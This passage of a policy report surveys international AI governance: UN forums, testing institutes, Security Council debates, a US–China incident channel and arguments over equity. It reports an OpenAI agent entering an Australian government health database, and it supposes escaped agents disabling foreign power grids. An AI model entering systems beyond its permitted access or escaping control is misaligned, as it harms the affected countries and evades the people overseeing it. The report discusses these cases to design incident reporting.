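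The panel's first report went to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and is open to every UN member. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that child protection stood out among the recurring themes. The summary records where views converged, and no government has to act on it. The chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, are supposed to work towards "common understandings" about priorities.

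### Institutes that test together

Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test AI models around the time of the Bletchley summit. Nine countries and the EU then formed an international network of these institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Kenya was the only African member, and China was not among the founders.

Members have tested the same models in parallel to learn how to make their results comparable. One exercise covered ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, in which safeguards may be weaker than in English. Even in a single language, results can differ because institutes run tests differently. For example, one institute might stop an AI agent after 50 steps and find that it completes 10% of hacking tasks, while another allows 200 steps and finds that it completes 40%. Both results would be correct, but a government that saw only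 the first would underestimate the danger.

Agreeing on such details takes time. In New Delhi, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared it to setting the distance that other aircraft must keep behind an Airbus A380. Singapore had to research and test the A380's wake turbulence extensively before it could set the rule.

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. All three dropped the word "safety" from their names. The network's narrower title may have made it easier for the United States to stay, since measurement is less controversial than regulation.

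The network gives its members no right to examine a foreign company's model, so an institute in Nairobi can test an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees. Southeast Asian countries have created a separate AI safety network. Digital Watch reports that Malaysia's minister Gobind Singh Deo wants it to develop ways to enforce its standards, so that they are not merely "strong on paper".

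### The Security Council

The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member state. Each decision needs votes from nine of the Council's 15 members and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and others in December 2024 and September 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that the meeting France called on 23 September 2026 was the first specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI.

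That day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government database of health statistics. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) mentions the case, and a headline in The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) says Australia learned of it only months later. The case is a clearer example of cross-border harm than the attack on Hugging Face, which, like OpenAI, is an American company. No international agreement on AI required anyone to tell Australia sooner.

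Four people from outside government addressed the Council: Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. All four wanted common arrangements for disclosing AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Hugging Face's Clément Delangue suggested requiring companies to share complete records of what their agents did. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

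Such a ban would add little by itself, because biological weapons are already illegal and a Security Council resolution has required every state since 2004 to stop private groups from making them. Amodei also proposes common tests of dangerous models and ways to verify countries' commitments. These would change more but would be harder to agree on.

Bengio asked for licences for frontier AI and rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he told the Council. "They can." The table shows how five Council members saw the issue. It draws on the accounts above and on *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

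| Country | Main concern | Who should make the rules |
|---|---|---|
| France | AI's abilities may outgrow people's capacity to understand, assess and control them | Countries together, within the UN |
| United States | Fear of rapid progress may lead to a pause | Each country for itself |
| Russia | People must stay in control of AI | Each country for itself; international talks only between governments and by consensus |
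| China | Terrorists may misuse AI, armies may misjudge one another, and rich countries may form exclusive blocs | All countries, with the UN as the main channel |
| Liberia | The world may wait for a disaster before it builds defences | The Council should be involved, but avoid both too many rules and too few |

Two of the five permanent members therefore want to leave control with national governments, and either could veto a binding resolution. The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* concludes that the permanent members do not agree enough even to create a dedicated committee. It recommends making better use of existing tools, such as regular briefings on AI, and argues that repeated debates may gradually turn phrases such as "meaningful human control" into accepted law. That could help over decades, but AI is changing much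 faster.

### The US–China channel and the Manchester Compact

The United States and China, which build most frontier AI, have had some direct talks about its risks. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026), an Associated Press report, says that China and the United States agreed to open a line of communication for AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence". Most researchers use that term for AI far more capable than people,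 but President Donald Trump prefers it as a name for AI in general.

Such a line could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If an escaped American AI agent shut down part of a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the United States had attacked them. A prompt call explaining what the agent was and how to stop it might prevent retaliation. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials from both countries had discussed such early warnings before the summit.

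However, the text announcing the channel does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. A channel is also useless if one side does not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. If governments agreed on a list of events that require a call, such as an AI agent escaping onto foreign computers, it would be harder for them to excuse a failure to call or answer.

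Britain wants a broader agreement. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, would seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

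The G20 is a sensible place to seek agreement on AI because the United States, China, India and the EU all belong to it. But its members act by consensus, and their statements do not bind them. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill. Britain may therefore ask other countries to promise independent checks before its own law requires such checks.

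UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for more at another Security Council debate on 24 November. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wants common minimum standards for frontier AI, common methods for assessing its risks, and an international framework for managing them under independent oversight. Of these, American officials are least likely to accept the independent oversight.

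### Why governments have not gone further

American opposition is narrower than the phrase "totally reject" suggests. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the administration was sceptical of international governing bodies but open to working with other countries on some threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). The channel with China fits this position because it creates no new authority over either country. A proposal for shared warnings or tests therefore has a better chance of American support than a proposal for an international regulator.

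China says it wants global rules, but with conditions. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the November debate that countries should not stretch the idea of national security or put up technological barriers. American limits on sales of advanced chips are the obvious target. To satisfy China, the United States would have to give up one of its main advantages, and it would want proof that China was keeping its promises. Chinese officials might then resist inspections as interference in their internal affairs, which Fu also opposes.

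Disputes over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, make it even harder for the United States and China to trust each other. On 8 September 2026, less than three weeks before the two countries announced their channel, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (TNW, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

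This dispute affects safety work because a thorough test may involve sending a model tens of thousands of questions and keeping the answers, which is also how a rival would distil it. An American company is unlikely to give a Chinese institute that kind of access. The two sides could exchange test methods and run the tests separately, but each would then have to trust the other's reported results.

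Governments also disagree about which dangers matter most. The United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General* records the Council's debate of September 2025. The American delegate called "so-called 'existential risks'" an ideological fixation that endangers progress. Pakistan's defence minister worried that AI would shorten the time for diplomacy in a war, Yemen's vice-president feared that terrorists would use it, and Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". A single treaty would have to satisfy all of them. Incident reporting avoids part of this problem, because governments can want to know about dangerous failures even if they rank the dangers differently.

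### The fear of being left behind

At the same debate, Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa had 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. On those figures, the rest of the world has about 22 times as much capacity per person. Someone could still use an AI model from California or Hangzhou to start an epidemic or launch a cyberattack that harms African countries.

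Many of their governments therefore want both protection from AI and access to it, and fear that rules made for protection will deny them access. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, report that Pakistan supported calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* adds that standards written mainly in rich countries may not address the needs of poorer ones.

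Whether pacing keeps latecomers out depends on where governments set the limit. If they capped new training runs at the size of the largest run so far, latecomers could still catch up. If they set the cap lower, companies that had already passed it could keep selling models that nobody else was allowed to match. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons made a similar distinction, and India has always refused to join it, calling it discriminatory.

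Safety rules can also favour large companies through their cost. Suppose testing and audits cost every developer $20 million a year. That would be a negligible expense for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, but it would take half the revenue of a start-up in Lagos that brings in $40 million. Kratsios made this argument in New Delhi, saying that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and isolates developing countries. The argument is a good reason to exempt small developers whose models are far from the frontier, as New York's law does, but a weak one for exempting the largest companies, which can easily afford the tests.

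The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both offer other countries access to AI. Kratsios announced American loans, export programmes and technical volunteers for countries that buy American AI. China offers open-source cooperation and membership of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind. These offers could help poorer countries use AI in schools and clinics, but they do not include a right to be warned when a foreign company's AI agent escapes, or to be compensated if it does damage.

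### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Climate negotiators faced the same conflict between shared danger and unequal means. Under the 1992 climate convention, countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities", which means that all must act, but richer countries, which caused more of the problem, must do more. Applied to AI, the principle might require countries with frontier developers to license training runs, pay for tests and warn others of incidents. Other countries would secure their own hospitals and banks and report the incidents they saw, with financial help from the first group.

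Climate history also shows how the principle can go wrong. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited only richer countries' emissions. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that put no limits on developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. About ten years later, China overtook the United States as the largest emitter. China still calls itself a developing country, so an AI treaty that used the same labels could exempt one of the two leading builders of frontier AI. A treaty could avoid this by attaching its strictest duties to the largest training runs, wherever they take place.

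Cuts in one country's emissions can make up for extra emissions elsewhere, but the safety of frontier AI is closer to a weakest-link good, where everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. An agreement can reasonably let poorer countries pay less, but it should not let developers there take more risk with the same kind of model.

Past blame is also a weaker basis for assigning duties on AI than on climate change. Scientists can estimate how much each country has emitted since the nineteenth century, but the worst harms from AI have not happened. It makes more sense to base duties on who controls the systems now and earns money from them. This would still place most of the cost on the United States, where Kratsios lists "equity" among the ideological obsessions that he says serve as excuses for bureaucracy. American officials might be more willing to pay for secure hospital networks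 and early warnings abroad if these were presented as protection for Americans, since an epidemic or a compromised network in another country can soon affect the United States.

### A few countries or all of them

The practical case for starting with the countries that build frontier AI is strong. The US and Chinese governments could between them supervise most of the leading developers, and they could share sensitive information with each other that neither would give to 193 countries.

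Consensus becomes much harder as a group grows. Suppose each country has a 95% chance of accepting a rule, independently of the others. Two countries would both accept it 90% of the time and 20 countries 36% of the time, but the chance that all 193 UN members would accept it is about one in 20,000. The real odds are better because governments persuade one another, but negotiators often get everyone's agreement by weakening the rule. Experts from many governments have discussed autonomous weapons in a formal UN group since 2016. In September 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty on them by 2026, and in November 2026 he was still asking governments to begin negotiating one.

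The General Assembly can avoid deadlock by voting, as it did when it appointed the scientific panel despite American opposition. But its resolutions cannot force a country to license training runs.

The weakness of a small group is that its members look after themselves. The builders of AI may both gain from a race that harms everyone else, as in one of Conitzer's examples. Even when they cooperate, they may not inform others. The announcements of the US–China channel mention no duty to warn third countries, so the channel might not have helped Australia. The group may also become too small as falling costs let more countries train AI.

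Countries outside the group have some power. At the New Delhi session, Jaan Tallinn, an investor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued that the rest of the world has more people and more economic power than the leading AI countries. But that power matters only if governments use it together, and each has a reason to let others confront the United States or China. As a modest first step, countries such as Australia, Brazil and Japan could all require any company selling AI there to tell them within a day if one of its agents enters their computers. They would not need American or Chinese consent, and a company would have to comply to keep all of those customers.

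Controls on frontier training have the best chance among the few governments that can enforce them, but warnings need to reach everyone. Universal bodies are better suited to spreading warnings, keeping a common body of evidence, and giving countries without frontier companies a place to object. The United States and China could link the two kinds of cooperation by agreeing to send any warning they exchange about an escaped agent to every country whose computers the agent may have reached.
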